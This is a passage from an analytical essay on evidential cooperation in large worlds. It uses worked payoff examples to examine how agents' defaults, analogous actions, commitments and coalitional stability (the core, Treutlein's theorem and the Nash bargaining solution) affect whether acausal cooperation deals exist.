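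Nobody knows how far below 1 it is. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that the agents whose decisions correlate with a given human's either roughly share that human's values or have values so hard to predict that trade with them would be impossible or very costly. If either is right, most deals between groups need very large benefit-to-cost ratios. Both arguments also matter for disputes about defaults, because when a group has barely enough relative influence for a deal, even a small disagreement about defaults can prevent it.

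### Defaults in large populations

Suppose clippers think that each stapler already makes d paperclips by default, while staplers think they would make only e. With equal numbers on both sides, the clippers need each stapler to make more than 2 + d, and the staplers will make less than 3 + e. A deal exists if d exceeds e by less than one paperclip. This margin stays the same if all the influences shrink together, so a deal in a large population can survive a change that could rule it out between two isolated agents. But the margin narrows if the influence across groups falls relative to the influence within them. If the ratio were 45 per cent, the margin would be just under half a paperclip.

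Help that other agents would give anyway can rule out cooperation in the million-agent model too. Almost all of the $30 you expect from sharing comes from agents with other values. If they would give away $1 of their $3 even without cooperating, your choice affects only the remaining $2. Sharing is then worth about $20.40, slightly less than the $21 from keeping the dollar.

This calculation assumes that the agents who share your values give nothing by default. If they gave too, you would have less to lose by cooperating, because some of the loss from their cooperation would happen anyway. Treutlein's condition for large populations measures both the losses through an agent's own type and the gains from other types relative to the default. An agent in a large population, unlike one dealing with a single partner, therefore needs a belief about what agents like herself would do by default.

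A clipper who habitually makes staples may have reason to continue even though she is free to stop. If she stops, other clippers probably stop too, which is good for paperclips, but staplers may also give up their custom of making paperclips. Whether she should stop depends on the same comparison of influences and benefits as joining a new deal. If the staplers' custom is generous enough and sufficiently correlated with hers, she has an evidential reason to keep making staples, even if she started without considering anyone in another part of the universe.

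## Which actions count as cooperative

Clippers and staplers know what cooperating means because their deal fixes how many paperclips and staples each will make, but most real choices have no option labelled "cooperate". *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* gives an example in which someone on Earth writes an article in favour of cooperation, and a distant agent changes the training of an AI system so that it reflects more moral views. Each may have helped the other's values, but neither action is evidence of the other unless they made the same decision in similar situations, and it is unclear whether they did.

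Finnveden describes evidential cooperation as taking an action that makes someone else more likely to take an analogous one. Near-copies with the same options can look for the same action. Agents with different options need a description that fits both their actions, and many natural descriptions refer to what the agents would otherwise have done. Nguyen and Aldred concede in their FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), that uncertainty about which actions count as cooperative is "a real challenge". They also know of unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ severely enough to make evidential cooperation irrelevant.

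### Splitting equally or giving more than usual

Suppose Carol by custom gives half of her 10 units to Alice's values, while Alice keeps all 10 of hers, and a unit is worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. If neither changes what she does, Carol ends up with 5 and Alice with 20.

Both agents then learn about evidential cooperation, and each wants to do whatever cooperative thing the other is doing. They might describe that as splitting their resources equally, or as giving ten percentage points more than they otherwise would. Each description is a rule for choosing an action based on an agent's situation, and two actions are analogous if the same rule produces both.

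| Rule | Carol gives | Alice gives | Carol's total | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Follow the local custom | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Split equally | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Give ten points more than the custom | 6 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| Give ten points more than if serving only yourself | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |

If the rule is to split equally, Carol carries on as before and Alice gives up half of what she has. Alice then gets 15, but she would get 20 if she refused and Carol still split equally. Even if Alice is certain that Carol will split equally if she does, she should join only if she thinks Carol is less than 50% likely to split equally if she refuses.

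Giving ten points more than the custom looks fairer, because each gives up 1 unit more than usual and gets 2 in return. But Carol ends up with 6, when she could have 10 by keeping everything, even if Alice gave her nothing. Unless she values the custom for its own sake, this rule can be rational for her only if a unit is worth more than six times as much to the recipient as to the giver.

In the last two rows, the agents agree on the words "ten points more than you otherwise would" but disagree about the default. If Carol starts from her custom, she gives 6 units. If Alice thinks that Carol would otherwise serve only herself, Alice expects 1. The equal split avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to a default. They can still disagree about who has contributed what, since Carol hasn't changed her behaviour.

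Nguyen and Aldred give a smaller example in a footnote to the FAQ. You can send another agent any sum of money. The other agent can pay $1 to give you $10, give you $1 at no cost to itself, or give you nothing. You might think its default is to give you the free $1, while it thinks its default is to give you nothing. If you both want to divide the gains equally, you will think you should send $5, and the other agent will think you should send $5.50.

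The other agent may regard handing over the free dollar as a modest act of cooperation, while you regard it as no cooperation at all. You also have no similar option, because every dollar you send costs you a dollar.

### Giving that would have happened anyway

If Carol keeps giving 5 units, her reason determines whether that is evidence about what Alice will do. Carol would give 5 whether she was splitting equally or following her local custom. Alice would give 5 under the first rule but nothing under the second, because her society has no such custom. An onlooker who thought the two rules equally likely would expect 2.5 units from Alice on average. Carol usually knows more than the onlooker about why she gives. If she is following the custom, her giving is evidence about other people with similar customs, but not about Alice.

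Suppose the argument for splitting equally has a 50 per cent chance of persuading both agents to give and otherwise persuades neither. If it fails, Alice gives nothing, but Carol still gives out of habit with probability h. An onlooker who sees Carol give should then believe that Alice gives with probability 1/(1 + h). This is 100 per cent if Carol has no such habit, about 56 per cent if h is 0.8, and 50 per cent if h is 1. When h is 1, Carol gives whether or not the argument persuades her, so seeing her give leaves the onlooker's estimate for Alice unchanged.

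Carol's continuing to give is weak evidence about Alice, but as long as there is some chance that Carol would stop, her stopping would show that the argument had failed and that Alice gives nothing. This could give Carol an evidential reason to continue if she did not know whether the argument had persuaded her. But she can usually tell, and she then already knows what her response to the argument can show about Alice. Whether she gives or stops adds nothing to this, just as someone who has noticed her craving for gum learns nothing more about her genes by chewing it.

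Nguyen and Aldred treat evidential influence as a property of particular decisions, not of agents. They also mention reasons to think an agent can use only a small fraction of her total influence on others. For instance, if Carol decides by thinking about evidential cooperation, her decision is evidence mainly about agents who also think about it.

### Describing the choice more abstractly

If what matters is how agents reason, they may be able to match their decisions at a higher level even when their physical actions differ. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes three agents who know that they make decisions in very similar ways. Each can either do nothing and receive some money, or do something, such as clapping her hands in one agent's case, that benefits one of the others instead.

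| Agent | Gets by doing nothing | Can instead | Total if all keep | Total if all give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | Give B $4 by clapping her hands | $1 | $7 |
| B | $1 | Give C $5 by whirring her antenna | $1 | $4 |
| C | $2 | Give A $7 by stamping her wheel | $2 | $5 |

Clapping and stamping have little in common, but if A thinks of her choice as keeping or giving money, the others probably think of theirs in the same way. Her giving is then evidence that C gives. Giving costs her $1, and she gains $7 if C gives, so she should give if this raises the probability that C gives by at least 14 percentage points. By the same calculation, B should give if this makes A at least 25 points more likely to give, and C should give if this makes B at least 40 points more likely to give.

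None of the three can repay the agent who helps her. Oesterheld made the general point in *Invitation to comment on a draft* that an agent can have reason to help someone who is certain never to help it, because doing so makes help from others in a similar position more likely.

It is less obvious whom to help when one agent's choice is evidence about another's but not the reverse. Suppose X's choice is evidence about Y's, Y's is evidence about Z's, and Z's is evidence about X's. The FAQ's tentative answer is that X should help Z. If everyone helps the agent whose choice is evidence about their own, Y helps X, so X's taking part is evidence that she will be helped. If X helped Y instead, and the others followed the same pattern, her choice would be evidence that Y helps Z, which doesn't benefit her.

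In the three-agent example, every sensible description of cooperation picks out the same actions, because giving also means doing something instead of nothing and always produces more money in total. This changes if B gets $6 by doing nothing. If cooperating means giving, and all three do it, B ends up with $4, which is less than she would have if everyone had kept their money. If cooperating means doing whatever produces the most money in total, B keeps her $6 and also gets $4 from A, while C gives away $7 and receives nothing.

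One arrangement that suits all three is for A and C to give and for B to give half of the time. They then get $7, $7 and $2.50 on average, compared with $1, $6 and $2 if they all keep their money. But they can't find this arrangement just by describing their options as keeping and giving. They have to start from what each would get without cooperation, so they need to agree about the defaults.

### One function or one procedure for everyone

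Oesterheld's compromise utility function, the weighted sum that all cooperators maximise, is a more general way to make different actions count as the same. The agents all make the same decision, to adopt this function, and then act according to their own options. If Carol and Alice give both sets of values equal weight, each gives away all 10 of her units, because a unit does twice as much good in the other's hands, and both end up with 20. Carol doesn't have to decide whether her customary 5 units count as a contribution, since she puts every unit where it adds most to the sum. Agents can maximise the sum without referring to a default, although they may need one to choose the weights.

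The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality) treats a single function for everyone as the ideal and discusses simpler heuristics for use in practice. Finnveden mentions two such heuristics. One is to be more inclined to help the values of agents whose decisions may correlate with one's own, and the other is to avoid actions with large side effects on those values.

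These heuristics are easier to follow than a formula, but they again depend on each agent's default action. The first, being more inclined to help, means helping more than before, so Carol, who already gives half, would have to give more, while Alice could satisfy it by giving a single unit. Dan could apply either heuristic to maintaining his dam, which would flood things that Bob values if neglected. If his default is to maintain the dam, neglecting it is a harm to avoid, and he already satisfies the second heuristic. If his default is neglect, maintaining the dam is help, and he can count it towards the first.

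Finnveden's own proposal is a procedure that each agent tries to approximate. The agent considers everyone else who is deciding what to do and looks for a joint policy, which recommends an action to each of them. The policy must meet three conditions:

1. The agent expects to do better by following it than by naively serving her own values, because her following it makes the others more likely to do their parts.
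2. Every other agent expects the same, given how much influence that agent thinks it has.
3. The policy is easy to coordinate on. For instance, it is Pareto optimal by the participants' own beliefs, it shares the gains fairly, and it either stands out or still works if others arrive at a slightly different policy.

The agent then does her part. She and the others share the decision to follow the procedure, even if following it means that one of them makes staples and another builds a dam. Finnveden argues that this decision is plausibly analogous across agents because the case for it is so general. That case doesn't rely on an agent's particular circumstances, and it supports departing from one's own values only when one expects to gain by doing so.

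The first condition assumes the own-values default. Under that default, Carol and Alice both start from 10, and if their influence on each other is high enough, giving everything away takes both to 20. Suppose Alice instead starts from what would happen if Carol's custom continued, which is 5 for Carol and 20 for herself. The policy with the largest equal gains is then for Carol to give 10 and Alice to give 5, which leaves Carol with 10 and Alice with 25. They will also give these amounts if Carol uses the own-values default while Alice uses the custom. To an onlooker, Alice's action would look just like an equal split. Both believe they are following the same procedure, but Carol ends up with what she would have had if neither had given anything.

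Finnveden has his own doubts about the procedure. It is easiest to defend when the agents know one another's beliefs, but distant agents would have to guess what others believe, and what others believe about others' beliefs. He also asks whether a rough attempt made in good faith is evidence that other agents carry out a much more advanced version, and what happens if sophisticated agents change the procedure on reflection. If they changed the baseline, for example, a human who carefully measured every policy against naive self-interest might be doing something with no counterpart among the agents she hopes to influence.

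Treutlein's model needs no procedure for matching actions. In a dependency equilibrium, Alice giving 5 units can be paired with Carol giving 10 just as easily as with Carol giving 5, so cooperation can be consistent even if the actions don't resemble each other. But the model doesn't give the agents a reason to believe in one distribution over another. The idea of analogous actions is meant to supply that reason.

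### Whether agents can make the same commitment

Nguyen and Aldred think that evidential cooperation can work even when no action is labelled "cooperate", because agents can all make the same abstract commitment to do their best from now on to benefit the aggregate values of the agents they cooperate with. In the FAQ, they base their optimism on three premises: that this commitment is natural enough to occur to many different agents, that agents can make it, and that they are all in a reasonably similar situation when they decide whether to make it.

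They support the first premise with a more general argument about reasoning. If there is one objectively rational way to reason, agents who reason well should come close to it. If there isn't, successful agents should still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Either way, some of them will discover something like evidential cooperation. It is therefore plausible that many agents will consider committing themselves to helping others, but less plausible that they will all have the same commitment in mind. Even the few people on Earth who have written about the subject, and who mostly read each other's work, have proposed a compromise function, a joint policy and a set of heuristics. These may be approximations of one another, but "aggregate values" doesn't specify whose values to include or how to weigh them.

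One commenter under the FAQ calls the claim "a huge crux" for how relevant evidential cooperation is to humans. The commenter doesn't find it totally implausible, but doubts that people can make the commitment, because sincerely intending to do something doesn't ensure that one's future self will do it. Suppose Alice resolves today to help a broad range of values, and next year she can do something much better for those values than for her own. Her choice next year may be evidence about what similar agents do in that situation. The commenter doubts that it is also evidence about whether agents in her present situation make the commitment, because by then she would know whether she was really maximising the broader set of values.

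A commitment to cooperate can fail if committing is stronger evidence about what other agents do than carrying out the commitment is. Suppose each unit Alice gives up is worth 3 units to the recipient, and another agent can do the same for her. When she considers committing, she takes her choice as evidence that the other agent is 50 percentage points more likely to commit too, so she expects 1.5 units back for each unit she promises. When the time comes to hand over a unit, she takes doing so as evidence that the other agent is only 10 points more likely to do the same. She now expects 0.3 units back and would prefer to keep the unit. If she can foresee this and can't prevent it, she hasn't committed herself to anything.

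People have cruder ways to bind themselves, such as joining communities with different values in order to absorb those values. The commenter is wary of these for three reasons. First, they could irreversibly change a person's values because of an argument she might later reject. An idealised agent could set its values to revert if the argument turned out to be confused, but humans can't. Second, the more specific the method, the less her decision resembles anyone else's. Third, the result may fall far short of the full commitment.

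So the second premise is more plausible for agents who can reliably fix their own future behaviour. Nguyen and Aldred's main practical proposal is to make future AI systems cooperative in this way, which would not depend on anyone's willpower once the systems existed. But people would still have to decide how hard to try, and the FAQ warns that a civilisation that makes only a superficial attempt gets evidence that similar civilisations do the same. If "doing your best" covers both a token effort and a serious one, agents can't expect a serious effort from others just because they all worded their commitments the same way.

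The third premise depends on the default. If Carol and Alice would each serve only their own values without the commitment, they are in the same position, because maximising the equally weighted sum takes each of them from 10 to 20. If Carol's custom would continue without the commitment, maximising the sum takes Carol from 5 to 20 and leaves Alice at 20. Describing the decision as a commitment makes the two actions look alike, but in this second case only Carol gains from it. Carol should not expect Alice to decide as she does if Alice is thinking about that difference.

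The FAQ quotes a remark by Paul Christiano that offers a possible answer. He suggests that the argument for evidential cooperation agrees with the common-sense idea that you have more reason to be kind to someone who would have been kind to you if your positions were reversed. If Alice had grown up in Carol's society, she would probably have given away half of her resources too. The difference in their habits then reflects their circumstances more than how they make decisions. Before learning which of the two she was, an agent would expect an average of 12.5 from the custom and 20 from the commitment, so she would choose the commitment.

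To reason this way, Alice has to be updateless, meaning that she follows the policy she would have chosen before learning her own situation. Nguyen and Aldred say that updatelessness arguably makes many interactions more symmetric, which strengthens the case for cooperating. But Alice then gives up an advantage she knows she has. Evidential decision theory alone doesn't require this, and an agent who reasons from her actual position could accept the rest of the argument and still decline to cooperate.

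Agents can also differ in what they know. If a distant superintelligence already knew every action humans take, it would see those actions as fixed and gain nothing by trying to influence them. The FAQ suggests that updatelessness might help here too, since the superintelligence could choose as it would have before it learned what humans do.

### Different values behind the same decision

Agents with different options can make the same abstract commitment, but their values may still affect whether they make it. Someone who already cares about fairness may find it natural to promote everyone's values, while someone who cares only about staples may see doing so as a tactic that requires sacrifice. If values do affect whether agents make the commitment, making it is better evidence about agents who share one's values than about others. This adds to DiGiovanni's concern that correlations may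 hold mainly among agents with the same values. He thinks his reason for scepticism applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler explains why such a pattern might arise. When two animals look and behave alike, the reason is usually common descent and less often convergent evolution. He expects the same of decisions. Two agents whose decisions match probably share experiences, genes or other features of their origins, and those features probably also shape their values. For their decisions to match, agents must process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, as well as accept compatible decision theories.

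Buhler thinks that these conditions are very demanding. A person may respond to the same argument differently depending on her mood or on who presents it, so her own decisions on different days may not match. He asks whether someone who has just had lunch is more likely to match herself before lunch or a random evential cooperator elsewhere in the universe. Nearly everyone would choose her earlier self, but this only shows that the correlation with her earlier self is stronger. Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, which makes it seem more fragile than it is. Even if a bad mood sometimes changes how a person responds to an argument, her decisions can still correlate partly with those of many strangers.

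His practical doubts don't depend on that simplification. He accepts that, in theory, humans should cooperate evidentially. But he argues that this changes what someone does only if there are correlated agents with different values. She must also be able to find out what those values are and how common each is, and know which actions would serve the resulting compromise better than pursuing her own values would. He concentrates on finding out the values, which he thinks is probably hopeless. Someone who guesses is more likely to waste her resources than to gain from trade, so she can probably best maximise the compromise function by doing what she would have done anyway.

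If Buhler is right, an agent could make the commitment sincerely and then act exactly as it would have by default. Every similar agent could do the same, and nobody would gain anything. Buhler wrote the essay in 2023 and has since cautioned that it may not reflect his current views. He also thinks DiGiovanni has made the same case better.

Nguyen and Aldred suggest that an agent may not need to know its partners individually. Even if humans can cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, the values of that set might be roughly representative of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all civilisations that arose through evolution. Buhler rejects this inference because agents who reached the same decision by the same narrow route are unlikely to be a random sample of all cooperators. Oesterheld claims only that weak evidence about other agents' values is available. He uses it to recommend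 broad measures such as moral pluralism, moral reflection and ordinary cooperation, and leaves the details to wiser descendants. Weak evidence may well be enough to identify things that many value systems would welcome, but it can't determine whether Alice should spend 1.85 or 2.24 units on Bob.

Nguyen and Aldred believe that the lack of a clear cooperative action only lowers the expected value of acting on evidential cooperation, by adding uncertainty or ruling out some partners. In a large population, this is true if the uncertainty weakens all correlations equally, because a deal depends only on relative influence. But agents who share values may also be more likely to describe their choices in the same way. Suppose that clippers always describe the choice as other clippers do, and staplers as other staplers do, but the two groups' descriptions have only an 80 per cent chance of matching.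 Each agent's influence on each member of the other group then falls from 0.1 to 0.08, while influence within each group stays at 0.2. The quantity that must exceed 1 for a deal to exist falls from 1.5 to 0.96, so even this modest risk of a mismatch rules out a deal between the groups.

### Beliefs that no observation can correct

Agents might also disagree about which actions are analogous even if neither is wrong about anything they could check. Suppose Alice keeps all her units, and she and Bob agree that, given this, the probability that he gives her a unit is 0.3. Alice thinks the probability would still have been 0.3 if she had given him a unit, but Bob thinks it would have been 0.9. If a unit is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the recipient, Bob's belief implies that Alice should have given him one, because she would have given up 1 and could have expected 1.2 more from him. Alice's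 belief implies that she was right to keep it. Because she kept it, they cannot tell from what happened which of them was mistaken.

Two agents could be equally good at predicting everything that actually happens and still reason differently about choices that nobody makes. Each choice tests at most the beliefs about the option taken, and distant agents don't see even that result. Bob might sincerely believe that he would match any commitment Alice made, while Alice believes that her commitment would make him less cooperative. She then makes no commitment, so neither belief is tested, even though both agents wanted to cooperate.

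Agents may disagree about what an agent's factual default is. If Alice is going to cooperate, no one will observe what Bob would have done if she had refused. Learning more about Bob's society could bring two agents' estimates closer together, but might not make them agree.

How serious this is depends on how similar the agents' methods of reasoning are. If only a few methods are good at predicting what agents can check, capable agents may converge on them and so also agree about what they can't check. This is easy to believe about near-copies, since hardly anyone doubts that a near-copy's decision would have changed with one's own, but harder to believe about agents with different histories and values, who have the most to gain from trade. Alice could look at how pairs of agents similar to her and Bob have behaved, including pairs in which the first agent gave. But she would have to decide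 which pairs were similar enough, and Bob might choose different ones.

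## Defaults when others can cooperate without you

If Alice turns down a deal with Bob and nobody else is involved, they both get the payoffs that their default actions produce. If there is a third agent, Bob may cooperate with that agent instead, which can leave Alice worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Her default payoff then depends on which deals the others would make without her.

### A game with three buttons

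Finnveden gives an example with three players, i, j and k, here called Ivan, Jane and Karl. Ivan can press a button that takes $1 from himself and $1 from Karl and gives Jane $3. Jane's button takes $1 from herself and $1 from Karl and gives Ivan $3. Karl's button takes $1 from himself and gives Ivan and Jane $1 each. Anyone can also send money to anyone else.

| What happens | Ivan | Jane | Karl | Total |
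|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ivan and Jane press | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three press | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |
| All press, then Ivan and Jane each send Karl $2 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $3 |
| All press, then Ivan and Jane each send Karl $0.75 | $2.25 | $2.25 | −$1.50 | $3 |

Every press adds a dollar to the total, so the three have the most to share if they all press. But Ivan and Jane can get $2 each without Karl, and Karl gets $0 if nobody cooperates. Giving each of them at least that much would take $4, and they can produce at most $3. Every three-way deal therefore leaves Ivan or Jane worse off than if they had excluded Karl, or leaves Karl worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

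A procedure that compares each deal with naive self-interest, like the one Finnveden proposes, would pick a deal that gives everyone more than $0, such as $1 each. Ivan has a good reason not to follow it, because if he cooperates with Jane at Karl's expense, Jane will probably do the same, and he needs only her help. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely.

### Whether Karl starts from zero

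By default, Karl leaves his button alone whether or not the others cooperate. But his default payoff is $0 if Ivan and Jane would serve only themselves, and −$2 if they would cooperate with each other.

−$2 looks more realistic as a prediction, since Ivan and Jane don't need Karl's consent. But $0 is easier to defend as a norm, because it is hard to see why they should be entitled to take Karl's money. Neither of them is making a threat, since they would press their buttons even if Karl had no choices. Finnveden allows that the outcome might change in a richer setting where treating people fairly matters and taking Karl below $0 counts as unfair.

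Suppose Karl accepts that Ivan and Jane will cooperate whatever he does. He can still trade with them, because he can produce $2 for them by giving up $1. In Finnveden's sketch, Karl reasons that helping them is evidence that they will send him money, leaving him with −$1.50 instead of −$2. This would happen if they each sent him 75 cents. Karl would give up $1 to get $1.50, so he would need an influence of more than two thirds on them. Ivan and Jane would each pay 75 cents to get $1, so they would need an influence of more than three quarters on Karl. If the payment is chosen well, the deal is possible when the product of the two influences exceeds one half, which means more than about 0.71 each if they are equal. Ivan and Jane need an influence of only one third on each other to make a deal between themselves, so they could easily be similar enough to cooperate with each other but not similar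 enough to Karl to bring him in.

Finnveden isn't sure that Karl could reasonably believe what this argument assumes he believes. The usual case for evidential cooperation assumes that if I don't cooperate, others probably won't either. Karl would prefer that they didn't, so if his joining is evidence that agents like Ivan and Jane cooperate with each other, that evidence counts against joining.

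He might also be unsure what they would do without him. If he thinks they would press their buttons with probability c and otherwise do nothing, his default payoff is −2c dollars. Even if he is certain that the others will do their part when he joins, he should accept −$1.50 only if c is above three quarters. Any deal that Ivan and Jane prefer to excluding him must give them more than $4 between them, which leaves him with less than −$1. If he thinks they are less than 50 per cent likely to cooperate without him, he won't find any such deal acceptable, even if everyone agrees about what each button does.

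If Ivan is sometimes in Karl's position himself, he may have an evidential reason to include Karl, similar to the reason agents can have to ignore threats. An agent who is in each of the three positions equally often averages about 67 cents a game if pairs always exclude the third player, and $1 if all three cooperate and share. But this reason doesn't help Karl if the agents in Ivan's and Jane's positions know they will never be in his.

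### The core

A coalition is a group of players who act together. A set of payoffs is coalitionally stable if no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving the compromise and acting on its own. The core is the set of all feasible payoffs that are coalitionally stable.

The disputed choice of Karl's default also determines whether the button game has any stable outcome, because whether a coalition can do better depends on how the players outside it respond. If Karl leaves and the others then serve only themselves, he can be sure of $0. Ivan and Jane can be sure of $4 between them, so no deal is stable (the core is empty). If the others would cooperate without him, Karl can only be sure of −$2. Deals that leave him with between −$2 and −$1 can then be stable, including the one that leaves him with −$1.50.

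Although distant agents never formally join or leave a compromise, Ivan can decide to aim at one with Jane alone, and if Jane reasons as he does, she may aim at the same one. Treutlein therefore regards stability as an important requirement for any compromise that evidential cooperators should choose. He shows that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always meet it.

### A pair that does better alone

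In Treutlein's Example 64, each player chooses how to act in their own part of the world, and a player's total payoff is the sum of what everyone's actions produce for them. The players are again called Ivan, Jane and Karl, and each cell lists what the action produces for them, in that order.

| | Serve own values | Help the pair | Help all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
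| Jane | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Karl | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If everyone serves their own values, they get 3 each. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives Ivan and Jane 4.33 each and Karl 5.67. But if Ivan and Jane both help only the pair, they get 5 each whatever Karl does, so the Nash solution is unstable.

The actions behind the solution make it look even stranger. Ivan and Jane each spend two thirds of their effort helping all three and one third helping just each other, while Karl serves only himself. Yet Karl gains 2.67, and Ivan and Jane gain 1.33 each. The solution allows this because it measures gains from a default in which Ivan and Jane don't even cooperate with each other. Each of them is 0.67 worse off than if they cooperated without Karl.

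Treutlein gives (5, 5, 3) as an example of a stable outcome. Every stable outcome in this game gives Karl exactly 3. To produce 2 units for Karl, either Ivan or Jane has to switch from helping the pair to helping all three, and they each lose half a unit. Karl can make up that loss only by giving up 3 units of his own. So once Ivan and Jane are cooperating, no trade with Karl would benefit both sides.

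The unstable solution still passes the test for a dependency equilibrium, because it gives everyone more than the own-values default. It relies on the belief that if Ivan departs from the compromise, Jane and Karl will serve themselves. Ivan could instead believe that if he helps only the pair, Jane will probably do so too. If he gives this a probability p and expects her to serve herself otherwise, helping only the pair is worth 2.5 + 2.5p to him, which is more than 4.33 if p is above about 0.73. The equilibrium test doesn't rule out this belief, which would lead him and Jane to abandon the compromise together.

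### When no stable outcome respects the own-values default

Karl loses nothing in Example 64 when the others exclude him. In Treutlein's Example 66, he loses a great deal.

| | Serve own values | Help the pair | Help all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Jane | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Karl | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Here Karl benefits by accident when Ivan and Jane pursue their separate goals. If all three serve their own values, Ivan and Jane get 5 each and Karl gets 15. Treutlein suggests imagining that Ivan and Jane also share a goal, which they can pursue instead. If they do, they get 8 each and Karl's payoff falls to 5.

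If Ivan and Jane both help all three, the payoffs are (6, 6, 17), which everyone prefers to the own-values default. This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution for that default, though Ivan and Jane would each prefer a payoff of 8.

No other compromise does better. Ivan and Jane will leave together unless the outcome is one they can't both improve on. Such an outcome could give them 8 each, or something lopsided like 8.5 and 6, but it always leaves Karl with 10 or less, and he needs at least 15 to match his own-values default. So if Karl can count on the others to serve only themselves after he leaves, the core is empty.

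Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against the own-values default. It is strong if the default is meant to predict what happens when an agent declines, since Ivan and Jane have no reason to stop cooperating with each other when Karl doesn't take part. It is weaker as an argument about what Karl deserves. He could say that he was doing well before the others discovered evidential cooperation, and that a theory of fair compromise shouldn't ignore his loss of 10. Ivan and Jane could reply that they never owed him the side effects of their separate projects.

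Weak correlations make Karl's position worse. Compared with serving himself, Ivan gives up 1 unit by helping the pair and gets 4 if Jane does the same, so he needs an influence on her of more than one quarter. If he helps all three, he gives up 2 units and gets only 3 from Jane, so he needs an influence of more than two thirds. If their influence on each other is between those values, Ivan and Jane have reason to make the deal that hurts Karl but not the one that benefits everybody.

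### A guarantee of stability, and what it assumes

Stable outcomes always exist if the agents who leave expect a bad enough response. One standard definition of the core assumes that outsiders respond in the worst way they can, including by carrying out threats. Treutlein prefers a milder assumption, under which each outsider may choose whichever action is worst for those who left, provided that it is part of a Pareto optimal plan for some group the outsider could belong to. This excludes ordinary threats, because a group that sacrifices its own interests to harm someone is not acting Pareto optimally. Under this assumption, a game with additively separable utilities always has at least one stable outcome (Treutlein's Theorem 65).

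The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with three players, Karl, Ivan and Jane. Suppose there is a payoff for each player such that any pair could secure its members' payoffs by leaving. Then all three can secure these payoffs together if each player divides their effort equally between what they would do in each of their two pairs. Karl gets half of what he and Ivan would produce for him as a pair, and half of what he and Jane would. Ivan and Jane spend the other halves of their effort on what they would do as a pair without him. That can't be worse for Karl than the responses he expected from outsiders, since he expected the worst. So he gets at least the payoff he could secure in either pair, and the same is true of Ivan and Jane. Treutlein proves this for any number of players and any suitable collection of groups, and then applies a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967.

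Additive separability matters here because it lets the players combine halves of different plans without the halves interfering with each other. The pessimism also matters, because if Karl expected Ivan and Jane to respond by serving their own values, he would count on 5 units from each, but as a pair they give him nothing. This is why the argument fails for the own-values default in Example 66.

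Treutlein's formula is more pessimistic than his description of it suggests. For each outsider, it takes the worst response across all the groups that outsider might join, including groups with members who have already left. If Ivan and Karl left together in Example 66, Jane would be on her own and would presumably serve her own values, which gives Karl 5 units. The formula still assumes that she gives him nothing, as she would if paired with Ivan. The theorem therefore guarantees stability only against groups that sometimes underestimate what they could get by leaving.

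### Testing the alternative default

Treutlein uses the same worst-case responses to propose a new default: the best payoff each agent can get by serving its own values when everyone else responds in the worst way short of a threat. In Example 66, this is still 5 for Ivan and Jane. Karl's default falls from 15 to 5 because he produces 5 for himself and gets nothing from the other two.

This is an improvement in one respect, because there is always a stable outcome that respects the new default. The theorem guarantees that a stable outcome exists, and every outcome that is stable in the theorem's sense gives each agent at least its new default, since an agent who got less would leave on its own. In Example 66, (8, 8, 5) is one such outcome.

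But Treutlein also presents the proposal as a way to get a stable bargaining solution, and the Nash rule doesn't produce one here. Between (8, 8, 5) and (6, 6, 17), Karl gains 6 units for every unit that Ivan and Jane each give up. Starting from (5, 5, 5), the product of the three gains is largest at the midpoint, (7, 7, 11), where it is 2 × 2 × 6 = 24. This outcome is unstable because Ivan and Jane can get 8 each by leaving.

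| Default in Example 66 | Default payoffs | Nash bargaining solution | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serve their own values | 5, 5, 15 | 6, 6, 17 | No |
| Treutlein's alternative | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 11 | No |
| Ivan and Jane cooperate without Karl | 8, 8, 5 | 8, 8, 5 | Yes |

In Example 64, the alternative default is still 3 for each player, so the Nash solution stays at (4.33, 4.33, 5.67) and is still unstable. The proposal therefore produces a stable compromise in neither of the games that Treutlein uses to show why one is needed.

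The instability comes from what two agents can secure together, but the alternative default measures only what each agent can secure alone. Lowering Karl's default further wouldn't be enough. If Ivan's and Jane's defaults stayed at 5, Karl's would have to fall to −4 before the Nash solution gave them 8 each, and no combination of actions in the game gives him less than 0. Raising Ivan's and Jane's defaults works only when they reach 8, which means treating their separate deal as the default.

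Treutlein points out that the Nash solution is always stable if the default is itself a stable outcome. This is not very useful, because by definition the whole group can't improve on a stable outcome for everyone at once. Agents who have found such a default have already settled nearly everything the bargaining rule was supposed to decide.

Another possible fix is to apply the Nash rule only to the stable outcomes. In Example 66, with defaults of 5 each, this favours either Ivan or Jane, even though their positions are identical. The outcome that treats them alike, (8, 8, 5), gives Karl no gain, so its product is zero. The product is largest when one of the pair gets about 8.40, the other 6.42 and Karl 6.98. Either Ivan or Jane could get the larger share, so there are two such outcomes, and the rule gives them no way to choose which one to aim at.

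### Predicting who would cooperate with whom

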